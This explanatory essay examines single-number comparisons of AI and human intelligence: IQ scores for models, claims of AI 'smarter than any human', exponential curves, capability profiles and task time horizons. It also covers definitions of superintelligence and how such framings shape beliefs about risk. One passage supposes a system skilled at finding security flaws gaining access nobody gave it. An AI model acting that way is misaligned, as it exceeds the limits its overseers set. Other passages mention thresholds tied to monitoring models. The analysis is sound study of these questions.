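# Single-number comparisons of AI and human intelligence, and their effect on beliefs about AI risk

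## Three ways of comparing AI with people

People often use a single figure or phrase to compare an AI system's abilities with those of humans. Heads of AI companies do this in interviews and essays, journalists do it in headlines, and in November 2026 one company proposed basing safety rules on such a figure. The comparison is usually an IQ score, a claim that AI is or soon will be smarter than any human, or a point on an exponential curve. Critics argue that one number cannot capture these abilities, and some researchers prefer more detailed descriptions, mainly the capability profile and the task time horizon.

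An IQ score ranks a person against a human reference population on a set of mental tests, using a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The headline of a Taiwanese news report, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), gave GPT-5.6, a language model from the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, an IQ of 136 and put it above 99% of people. The percentage follows from the scale, because 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean and, on a bell curve, a little over 99% of people fall below that point. The score came from TrackingAI, a website that gives models two sets of puzzles. One is in the style of a public test from the high-IQ society Mensa, and the site keeps the other unpublished so that models are less likely to have been trained on its questions. The reporter acknowledged that such a score mostly reflects abstract reasoning and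 pattern recognition, and is not a full guide to factual accuracy or performance on long tasks. Others use the scale more loosely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put progress at about one standard deviation of IQ a year, in a remark that Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* reproduces.

Calling an AI system "smarter than any human" ranks it above every person without giving a number, and usually without naming the tasks. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI, made the claim at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he expected that there might be "AI that is smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than the year after. He added that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. That is a much higher bar, since humanity as a whole knows and does far more than its most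 capable member. AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks is usually called superintelligence, though speakers also use the word for weaker or stronger systems.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in equal periods. If it starts at Q and doubles every D months, it reaches Q × 2^(t/D) after t months, so a doubling time of six months means a sixteenfold rise in two years. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if exponential growth continues, it can only be a few years before AI is "better than humans at essentially everything". He acknowledged that it may not continue, but pointed to a decade-long track record.

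Exponential growth means repeated doubling, which makes sense for hours, dollars and computer chips but not for IQ. Brock (2026) observes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the IQ scale has no zero, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person who scores 70. In another passage of his essay, excerpted by the supercomputing writer Glenn Lockwood, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities", but cognitive capabilities have no agreed unit. The choice of unit also determines the shape of the curve. Brock quotes Altman's view that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. On that view, exponential growth in resources produces linear growth in intelligence, so the same few years of progress look explosive on a graph of resources and steady on a graph of intelligence.

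These choices matter more since OpenAI's proposal of late November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They favor measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki (2026) makes a serious case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a program to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a very large body of text. If one process produces all the abilities, one number might track them. But perplexity has no human reference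 population, so no score marks the human average. OpenAI has therefore proposed a limit relative to people in a unit that compares models with one another. Altman and Brockman suggest tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they give no value for it.

### Two more detailed descriptions

A capability profile describes an AI system by separate scores or levels for separate abilities. Averaging those scores into one number can hide large differences between systems. The website AI IQ, created by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, groups twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. It converts each result into an implied IQ using hand-calibrated curves, then takes the unweighted mean of the four categories. A system with 130 in every category and one with 160, 150, 130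 and 80 would both get an overall score of 130, and only the profile would show a buyer that the second is a poor choice for work that depends on its weakest ability. However, a profile is harder to remember than a single number, and someone must decide which abilities to include and what counts as human level in each. VentureBeat, which described the site in May 2026, quoted a technology commentator who found the single scale "much easier" to follow than "another giant leaderboard table".

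The task time horizon is also a single number, but its unit is time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system is estimated to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A horizon of two hours would mean that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the system itself may finish or fail in minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the measure well known through a graph of successive models' horizons, and Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, cites its estimate for one Anthropic model as human hours of work at 50% reliability. The measure is also used more loosely. Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) quoted Altman on systems that could do "tasks that would take a person centuries", which uses the same kind of unit but gives no success rate. Because hours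 have a true zero, a time horizon can double, and a series of them can form an exponential curve in the strict sense. The horizon is therefore an alternative to the curve in Amodei's essay, and also one of the few measures that could give that curve a labelled axis.

### Four ways to mislead

A comparison with people can mislead about the level of ability, that is, about how good the system is at whatever the comparison covers. In May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stood at about 131 on AI IQ and at 141 on a ranking that draws on TrackingAI's Mensa-style test. In a human population the lower score belongs to roughly one person in fifty and the higher to one in three hundred, and nothing about the model differed except who had scored it. Perplexity can err in the other direction. On OpenAI's own graph GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, sit close together, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI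 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out. He puts most of the progress between them down to training that comes after the text-prediction stage, which perplexity does not capture. A reader who took the score for an IQ would conclude that the two models were about equally able. (A change in how the models cut text into pieces may also distort the graph, and Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one metric among several.)

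A single number can also mislead people about how even an AI's abilities are across tasks. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, and that this does not hold for AI. Researchers call such systems jagged because they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similar or easier. A human IQ score is informative largely because people's skills tend to go together. Anyone who hears that a colleague has an IQ of 136 can guess a good deal about how the colleague will handle an unfamiliar form or a set of directions, and is likely to make the same kind of guess about a machine.

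The third kind of error is about when AI will become more capable. Musk and Amodei gave explicit dates, which can be checked once they pass. A score alone includes no date, so readers supply their own, perhaps by assuming that the system will stay about as capable as it is now. Experts do this too. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), recalls thinking a few model generations earlier that the current methods were about to level off, a view he now calls "dumb."

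Last, a comparison can mislead about how dangerous the system is. Danger depends on ability, but also on how many copies run, what they can access, who directs them and what safeguards are in place. Amodei's best-known image accounts for numbers as well as ability. He asks readers to picture a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and the size of the population is as alarming as its ability. The "smarter than any human" framing is less suited to his greatest worry, biological weapons. He fears that AI will help unskilled people to kill on a large scale, and a system well below the level of the best biologists could do that if it helped a novice enough. The comparison can therefore mislead people into thinking that this risk begins only with superintelligence.

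A single score can describe an AI's level fairly well and still mislead people about its evenness. AI IQ put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 136, the highest score on the site in May 2026. It was fair to call the model "well above most people" on hard tests of mathematics, coding and abstract puzzles. But a critic quoted by VentureBeat noted that the same model failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces that few people with an IQ of 136 would find hard. The score also gave no information about danger, since none of the twelve benchmarks measures access, intentions or safeguards. Adding a brief qualification can prevent some of these misunderstandings. Altman, for example, combined a bold claim about level and timing with a fair warning about evenness. He told the German newspaper Die Welt, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), that he would be very surprised if there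 were no models by 2030 that do things people cannot, but he allowed that AI might still be unable to do some things that people find easy.

### Accuracy and effect

Evidence about AI systems and the meaning of measurements can show whether a comparison is accurate, but finding out whether it changes what people believe or support requires evidence about people. Even if every objection to giving machines an IQ score is correct, readers will respond to the score in different ways. Some will ignore it, while others will picture a very clever person and trust the system with work it cannot do. A reader who thought chatbots were glorified autocomplete may come away with a more accurate idea of their level. An accurate comparison can also leave a false impression, because a reader can study a careful profile and remember only its most impressive result.

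Writers on both sides of the argument tend to conflate the two. Mitchell holds that the metaphors people choose for AI strongly affect how they regulate it. On this view, people who see AI as a tool will want rules like those for medical devices, while people who see it as an agent that may go "rogue" will want more aggressive measures, such as limits on computing power. That is plausible, but fear of AI might also lead people to describe it as an agent. Amodei wrote his essay "to jolt people awake" and acknowledged that the attempt might be futile.

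Hotz's post is a single case and can settle little. Its headline declares AI smarter than him, and the post lists a few specific feats: one model writes better small blocks of code than he does, another writes better programs for graphics chips, and a third ran a team of other models that built him a server. Hotz reports that all this makes him take AI safety more seriously. The headline's wording can hardly have caused that change, since he wrote it himself after watching the models work. Although he is more worried, he does not plainly support a halt. He would welcome a pause if one could happen by magic, but he fears that a real one would centralize power. Belief about risk and support for a policy can change separately, so a study can't treat one as a measure of the other.

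Four kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Theory can show what conditions a score must meet to mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, but not how readers interpret the score. Tests of AI systems can show how strong their abilities are and how much they vary across tasks, and so whether a given comparison fits a given model. Surveys can show what people believe about AI and which beliefs go together, but not whether a framing caused those beliefs or appealed to people who already held them. Experiments that randomly assign people to different wordings can show that a wording changed a belief or a policy preference, at least for the people in the study and over the period in which researchers surveyed them.

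## What IQ scores and "smarter than any human" can mean for a machine

An IQ score starts as a count of correct answers. To interpret the count, the test's publisher gives the same questions to a norm group, usually a few thousand people who roughly match the population, and works out their average and standard deviation. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, applies the standard formula to language models:

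IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (X − μ) / σ

Here X is the test-taker's raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human norm group. Suppose the norm group averages 40 correct answers out of 60, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone who gets 52 right is 1.5 standard deviations above average and has an IQ of 122.5. (Many publishers go by rank instead. They find what share of the norm group scored lower, and assign the IQ that has the same share below it on a bell curve. The bell shape of IQ scores is then a product of the method, and no discovery about minds.)

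Anyone can enter a model's raw score into the formula. The result shows where that score would fall among the people in the norm group. On this imaginary test, the highest possible IQ is 137.5, for a perfect score of 60. If three successive models answered everything correctly, all three would get this maximum, and a reader of the chart might conclude that progress had stopped when the test was simply too easy to measure further improvement.

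### Scores that no person has

On a bell curve, each IQ score corresponds to a rarity. One person in 44 scores above 130, and one in 741 above 145. A publisher that uses a sample of 2,000 people to set a test's scale should expect to find two or three who score above 145, and has a 94% chance of finding nobody above 160. Higher scores therefore depend on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape in a range where there is almost no one to check it against. A score of about 195 corresponds to one person in 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive. No test could establish that the most intelligent living person has an IQ of 195, but a higher score cannot correspond to any living person's rank.

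This matters for Altman's remark that AI gains about one standard deviation of IQ a year, a rough impression he called unscientific. Taken literally, with gains of 15 points a year starting from the human average, the remark implies the following.

| Years of progress | IQ | Rarity | Expected number of people above it, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 in 2 | 4.1 billion |
| 1 | 115 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
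| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 187 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 741 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,350 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0 |

The model gains 15 points every year. In the first year it passes about two thirds of the people still ahead of it, and in the sixth it passes more than 99% of those who remain. So while its IQ rises steadily, the rarity of its score grows faster than exponentially. After a little more than six years the remark no longer has a human meaning, since a score would be as rare as one in 780 billion, and 780 billion is several times the number of people who have ever lived.

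*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a blog post from mid-2026, uses the bell curve to convert the rarity of people who can match a model into an IQ, rather than giving the model an IQ test. About 7,000 Americans a year, from a birth cohort of 4.1 million, qualify for the AIME, a mathematics contest. That is one in 600, equivalent to an IQ of 144. An American achieves a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad about once every two years, which is one in 8 million, or an IQ of 177. In July 2026 AI systems achieved perfect scores there under the official grading, so the post gives them a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

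The method is transparent, but it treats the rarity of an achievement as the rarity of an ability, and most teenagers never train for the Olympiad. If better schooling made perfect scores ten times as common, the same machine performance would earn a score of about 171 instead of 177. As the post acknowledges, the human scale ends once machines outperform everyone on it. After that, people can only compare machines with each other.

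An IQ point is a fifteenth of the standard deviation of scores among people, so IQ points don't measure anything beyond the most able person. Height can be compared beyond the human range because the length of a meter doesn't depend on people. A giraffe 5.5 meters tall is more than 50 standard deviations above the average man, and the comparison is clear even though no man has ever been that tall.

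### Whether the test measures the same thing

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical dimension derived from this pattern the general factor. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Reddy uses, places this factor above nine broad abilities, such as reasoning and accumulated knowledge, and places about 70 narrow abilities below those. Gabriel Alfour's *There is no IQ for AI* gives the example that knowing how good a person is at either vocabulary or arithmetic helps predict how good they are at the other. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on one will score, on average, one standard deviation above the mean on the other.

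In *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor attributes much of this pattern to nearly all humans having about the same mental architecture. A person in whom that architecture works better will tend to do better at many tasks. Language models differ from people in architecture and from one another in size and training. Researchers have found general factors in AI benchmark scores too, but these need not be the same as the human one.

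"GPT-5.6 has an IQ of 136" may therefore mean only that the model answered as many puzzles correctly as a person in the top 1%. Warne (2025), in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects even that. Warne, a psychologist at the company behind an IQ test, argues that an IQ score is a person's standing within a human population, to which no AI belongs. He is right about the definition, and "scored like a person with an IQ of 136" would be more careful wording. But his further claim that AI does not generalize beyond what it has learned is out of date, because by July 2026 AI had disproved the general Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

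Most people who see the headline will suppose that the model can reason as well as a person with an IQ of 136. That conclusion follows only if the test measures the same thing in the same way in models and in people, a condition called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the problem to placing a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

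They express the relation between an answer and the underlying trait in a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on a question, and ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait. The loading λ is how strongly X depends on ξ, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is noise. Measurement invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of each possible score, whichever group they come from. In symbols, F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of scores.

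A hypothetical vocabulary test shows what goes wrong when scores relate to a trait differently in people and in language models. Suppose that people score 50 + 10ξ on average, where ξ is their level of the trait in standard deviations from the mean, while language models, which were trained on a large part of everything ever published, score 80 + 2ξ. A model with an average level of the trait scores 80, but anyone who applies the human equation to that score will infer a ξ of 3, or an IQ of 145. Two models with ξ values of −1 and +1 score 78 and 82, which the human equation converts to IQs of 142 and 148. Both IQs are too high, and a real gap of 30 points appears as 6.

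Weaker forms of invariance support weaker claims. If only the loadings match, scores can be used to measure how much models have changed, but not their level relative to people. If the models in the example had scored 80 + 10ξ, an average one would still appear to have an IQ of 145, but a real gain of one standard deviation would correctly appear as 15 points. Altman's remark about yearly gains therefore requires only equal loadings, while the headline about GPT-5.6 also requires equal baselines.

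Researchers can check this by estimating the equation separately for people and for models and testing whether the parameters differ. But for models, it is hard to say what to sample. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them variants of a few originals. Researchers also have not agreed on whether a model is comparable to one person or to a whole population.

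Most of the direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people. The results still sometimes passed a common test of quality, which checks whether answers to related questions are consistent, so a researcher who ran only that check would have missed the problem. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that either the models lack personality in the human sense or the tests measure something else in them. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung,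 Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite.

These results apply only partly to IQ tests. A habit of agreeing with everything makes personality questionnaire scores unreliable but does little harm on a puzzle with one right answer. But there are other reasons to doubt that ability tests are invariant. Some models were trained on the questions, or very similar ones, which raises their scores without raising the ability being tested. Features unrelated to ability can also change a question's difficulty. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, and several models did much worse. People and models may still share a trait that an IQ test measures, but anyone who claims they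 do needs evidence beyond the score itself.

### Definitions of superintelligence

"Smarter than any human" avoids some of these difficulties because it gives no number. It still does not specify which tasks count, whom the machine has to beat, or by how much, and well-known definitions differ on these points.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument requires much less than his definition, since a machine that far surpassed everyone only at designing AI would be enough. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for an intellect whose performance "greatly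 exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes both definitions, along with a further level that Bostrom calls "strong superintelligence", vastly above the combined abilities of all living people. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than all of humanity collectively in 2030 or 2031 is closer to this further level.

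The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The prohibition's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the campaign's supporters have used two definitions. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A signatory writing for the technology site Stuff described systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Read strictly, "most" could mean 51% of tasks, so a system might meet the press release's definition years before it met the signatory's, or without ever meeting the signatory's.

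The claim that a machine outperforms all humans at most tasks can also be read in two ways. Suppose ten specialists each score 95 at their own task and 30 at the other nine, and a machine scores 80 at all ten. The machine beats every specialist at nine tasks out of ten, so in one sense it outperforms all of them at most tasks. But it doesn't beat everybody at any task, because each task has a specialist who does better. The press release most naturally means that on most tasks the machine must beat the best person in the world at that task, which is much harder than being a better all-rounder than anyone alive.

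Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to take people out of the definition altogether. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent π (any person, animal or program) by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments count for much more. Υ puts an octopus, a chess program and a physicist on a single scale without needing a norm group. "Smarter than any human" would mean having a higher Υ than any human. However, no program can calculate K for every environment, and K also depends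 on the programming language. If a game's shortest program is 10 bits shorter in one language than in another, the game counts 1,024 times as much in the first language.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, argued that people tend to imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a longer line that included mice and chimpanzees, he argued, the two would be almost at the same point, since their brains have nearly the same design. An AI that had spent years getting from mouse to chimpanzee might then pass both humans very quickly. This is a fair warning about IQ. Its unit is based on the spread among people, so it makes human differences look large even if they are small by another standard. But Yudkowsky's line has no unit, so the distances on it are his judgment. It is also unclear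 where on the line a system would go if it does mathematics better than nearly everyone but misreads a clock.

### Better at everything

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that we can call a machine smarter than a person without placing both on a single scale. He gave the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and judging which pitches to swing at. Every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better center fielder than he is, regardless of how much running matters compared with throwing.

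The argument holds for any number of abilities. If a system scores higher than a person on every one, its weighted average is also higher for any positive weights. The abilities don't need a common unit, because each comparison is within a single ability. This is the best defense of "smarter than any human", and it works. The phrase has a clear meaning for a system that is ahead on every dimension of intelligence, however many there are.

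When a system is ahead of a person on some abilities and behind on another, which of them scores higher overall can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose a system scores 95, 90 and 20 on three abilities, and a person scores 60 on each. If the abilities count equally, the system leads by 68 to 60. If the third counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the system trails by 56 to 60. The person leads once the third ability's share passes about 45%, and nothing about the system or the person determines whether the right share is 33% or 50%. The system also trails with equal weights if the 68 is replaced by a geometric mean, which penalizes a very low score more heavily and gives it 56. Every method would put the system ahead only if its third score rose above 60.

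The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale of intelligence mainly because someone can always choose and weight tasks in a different, equally plausible way and get a very different score. Real benchmarks have the same problem. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If each of those questions counts equally, a model that improved by 10 percentage points in law and got 50 points worse in chemistry would score higher overall, because it would gain about 176 correct answers and lose about 152. Law gets nearly six times the weight of chemistry because it has more questions, and presumably nobody thinks it is that much better a sign of intelligence.

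The weights behind a single score need not be arbitrary, but they depend on what the score is for. Economists who measure inflation have no true rate of exchange between bread and rent, so they weight each by what households spend on it, and the resulting index is very useful. Someone could similarly weight AI abilities by the hours people spend using them at work. That would be a sensible measure of economic usefulness, and perhaps the best single number for an employer or a finance ministry. Someone worried about biological weapons would need other weights, and the two indexes could rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

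It is also unclear which abilities belong on the list. A reader who commented on Felten's post observed that everyone knows the component skills of a center fielder, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence. A machine that leads on all 50 abilities in one list may trail on an ability the list omits. No machine can outperform people at literally every task, because a careful adult can always draw at tic-tac-toe. Definitions therefore use "virtually all" or "essentially all", which makes it important to know which tasks are left out. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. If he is right, Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 will be hard to score, because people will be able to cite some tasks as evidence that it came true and others as evidence that it didn't.

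### The dispute over a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, went further in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asked readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. He argued that there is no evidence for such a ranking, and that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. His conclusion doesn't follow, for the reason Felten gave. A squirrel and a person have no clear order because each is better at something, but a machine that was better than both at everything would rank above both.

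Kelly also argued that engineers cannot optimize everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialized ones, and no single entity will outdo people at everything they do. Felten's example does not answer this argument. Such trade-offs are real, but they hold between designs with the same resources. A phone is a compromise among many functions, yet it takes better pictures than an ordinary digital camera from the 1990s and calculates faster than a pocket calculator. A machine also has to beat only human beings, who are themselves a compromise, and not the best possible specialist. Developments since 2017 count against Kelly's view too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* lists conversation about science, building websites, live spoken translation and drafting a serviceable will among the things AI can now do, and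 a general-purpose chatbot does most of them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold a more cautious version of the same view. They allow that a system could in principle beat people at everything, but think it unlikely while its architecture differs so much from the brain's. They expect "strange intelligence", far above people at some things and far below them at others. They argue that neither a single success nor a single failure proves much about a system's general intelligence. A program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become like a normal human before it becomes superintelligent may wait for a stage that never comes and be caught off guard.

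François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, objects that such scales rank skill rather than intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separated skill at a task from efficiency at learning new ones, and argued that only the second should be called intelligence. A student might learn a card game in three rounds and a program in ten million, yet the two might then play equally well. Because enough training data can produce skill, Chollet would not take superhuman scores on a thousand familiar tasks as evidence of superhuman intelligence. Even under this definition, a system that can break into a power grid is equally dangerous whether it learned from ten examples or ten trillion. The distinction matters most for predicting how a system will perform, because one that learns inefficiently may do badly on the first task its training did not cover.

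Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists at Princeton, think the argument about scales is largely irrelevant. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have brains much like those of people 10,000 years ago but far more power, thanks to tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge. In their view, people should control how much power they let AI systems have, and a claim that a system is smarter than any human does not determine how much that should be. This seems right, but intelligence and power are not independent. A system that is very good at finding security flaws can gain access that nobody gave it, and people readily give more work and permissions to systems that perform well.

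Critics of AI risk sometimes rely on a single scale themselves. *Superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who observed that many people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them has been able to raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100. He suggested that if intelligent beings can't do that, there is little reason to expect a machine to make itself more intelligent. But the distance between two IQ scores doesn't measure how hard it is to get from one to the other. Nobody can rewrite a brain, but developers change and retrain software all the time. Arguments for an intelligence explosion don't depend on a single scale either. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* argues that they still work, and become only "slightly weaker", if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities. The bundle does have to include the abilities needed to build better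 AI.

Alfour, who is very worried about extinction, thinks the idea of an AI IQ harms the debate about risk. Almost nobody defends the idea when asked, he writes, but many people reason as if it were true. They talk of "dog-level" AI, or expect systems to pass through visible thresholds and, at one of them, cause a frightening but survivable accident that will persuade governments to act. Alfour replies that AI abilities have always arrived in an order people didn't expect. Researchers once considered chess and logic the highest forms of thought, then art and language, and machines did well at all of these before anyone agreed that they had general intelligence.

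One of his commenters disagreed, arguing that models which improve at one task generally improve at many others, and that this is evidence for a general factor. But the commenter thought that a strong general factor would make warnings less likely than uneven abilities would, because dangerous abilities would tend to arrive together. In that case, a system able to carry out a small, alarming attack would probably soon be able to carry out a catastrophic one.

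## What human tests show about AI systems, and what a profile adds

The most direct way to compare models with people is to give the models a test that psychologists use on people. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the standard clinical IQ test, for six models from 2024 or earlier. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers against human norms. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning, which the test measures with picture puzzles. Its verbal comprehension score would put it in the top 0.3% of people, and its perceptual reasoning score in the bottom 0.3%. The three scores average 116, which would suggest fairly good ability across the board, but each score is at least 25 points from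 that average. Among the verbal questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came in the top 0.1% for general knowledge but the bottom 10% for vocabulary.

The visual weakness has since shrunk. Models already scored at the top of some Wechsler subtests, so the same researchers wrote a harder set of 428 questions, in which the longest string to remember has 1,600 items instead of nine. One subtest presents algebra puzzles about balanced scales in words, and another presents puzzles of the same mathematical form in pictures.

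| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra puzzles in words | 62% | 97% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 28% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 36% | 80% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 55% | 80% |

The older model did more than twice as well with words as with pictures, while the newer one did equally well with both. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' newest results make it hard to believe their claim that visual-perceptual organization "remained largely stagnant", or their suspicion that the models' architecture limits it. Picture tasks remain the newer model's weakest area, but the new questions have no human norms, so it is unclear whether 80% is worse than an ordinary person would score.

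### How AI IQ calculates a score

AI IQ, the site that put GPT-5.5 at about 136, uses hand-set curves to convert benchmark results into scores in four categories, then averages them. According to VentureBeat, the site uses two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles for abstract reasoning, four benchmarks for mathematics, ranging from contest problems to research-level ones, and three each for programming and academic reasoning. It sets a low maximum score for benchmarks that are easy or that models may have seen in training, so a model can't earn a high IQ by doing well on them.

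A model needs results in at least two categories, and the method lowers its score where results are missing. Companies choose which results to publish, but the site argues that under its rules, gaps in coverage "cannot make a model look better by omission". VentureBeat argues that buyers would be worse off if they had to read every provider's benchmark tables, since at least 14 major providers sell more than 50 advanced models and each advertises its own selection of benchmarks. AI IQ also plots each score against cost, and a buyer can use that chart without believing that any of the models has an IQ. In May 2026 the top models cost more than $30 for a large standard task, while models with scores between 112 and 120 cost about $1 to $5.

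The site shows the shapes of its curves but doesn't publish the exact formulas or the underlying data, which critics complained about. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with people than for comparisons between models. If the academic curve gave scores 20 points too high, every model's overall score would be about 5 points too high, and the models' ranking would hardly change. But the claim that a model is more intelligent than 99% of people depends entirely on the curves being right.

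The IQ assigned to GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, depends heavily on the test. AI IQ puts it at about 75, in the bottom 5% of people, while Reddy gives it 99. On the Wechsler subtests it scored 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning. AI IQ's figure is low because the site uses benchmarks chosen to be hard for 2026 models, and this low starting point makes later progress look dramatic. The site's best score rose by about 60 points in 30 months, or 1.6 standard deviations a year, which is faster than Altman's rough estimate of one standard deviation a year.

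### Marking errors and leaked questions

The marking method alone can change a score greatly. In the November 2025 study that produced the figure of 99, Reddy marked 1,800 answers from language models in two ways. One method gave credit only for an exact match, so if the expected answer was "Paris", a model that replied "The capital of France is Paris" got nothing. The other used a language model to judge whether the answer contained the right idea. The average mark in mathematics was 0.71 from the judge and 0.26 from exact matching. A human examiner would accept the sentence about Paris, so much of that gap comes from exact matching rejecting correct answers because they were wordy.

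Converting the scores to IQ added another large discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 121 from the standard formula and 81 from a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question. Reddy concludes that giving human tests to machines at all is a category error, but the mathematics result shows only that testers should accept correct answers however a model phrases them. The rest of the study should be treated with caution because its abstract and tables contradict each other. According to the abstract, exact matching gave models almost no credit for general knowledge, but the tables show every model with a perfect score.

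Leaked questions, by contrast, make models look better than they are. In The Yale Review, Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. She points out that people who design tests for humans could safely assume that nobody had memorized thousands of books and a large part of the internet. TrackingAI's unpublished puzzles and AI IQ's low ceilings are two responses to this problem. Another is to rephrase the questions and see whether the score falls.

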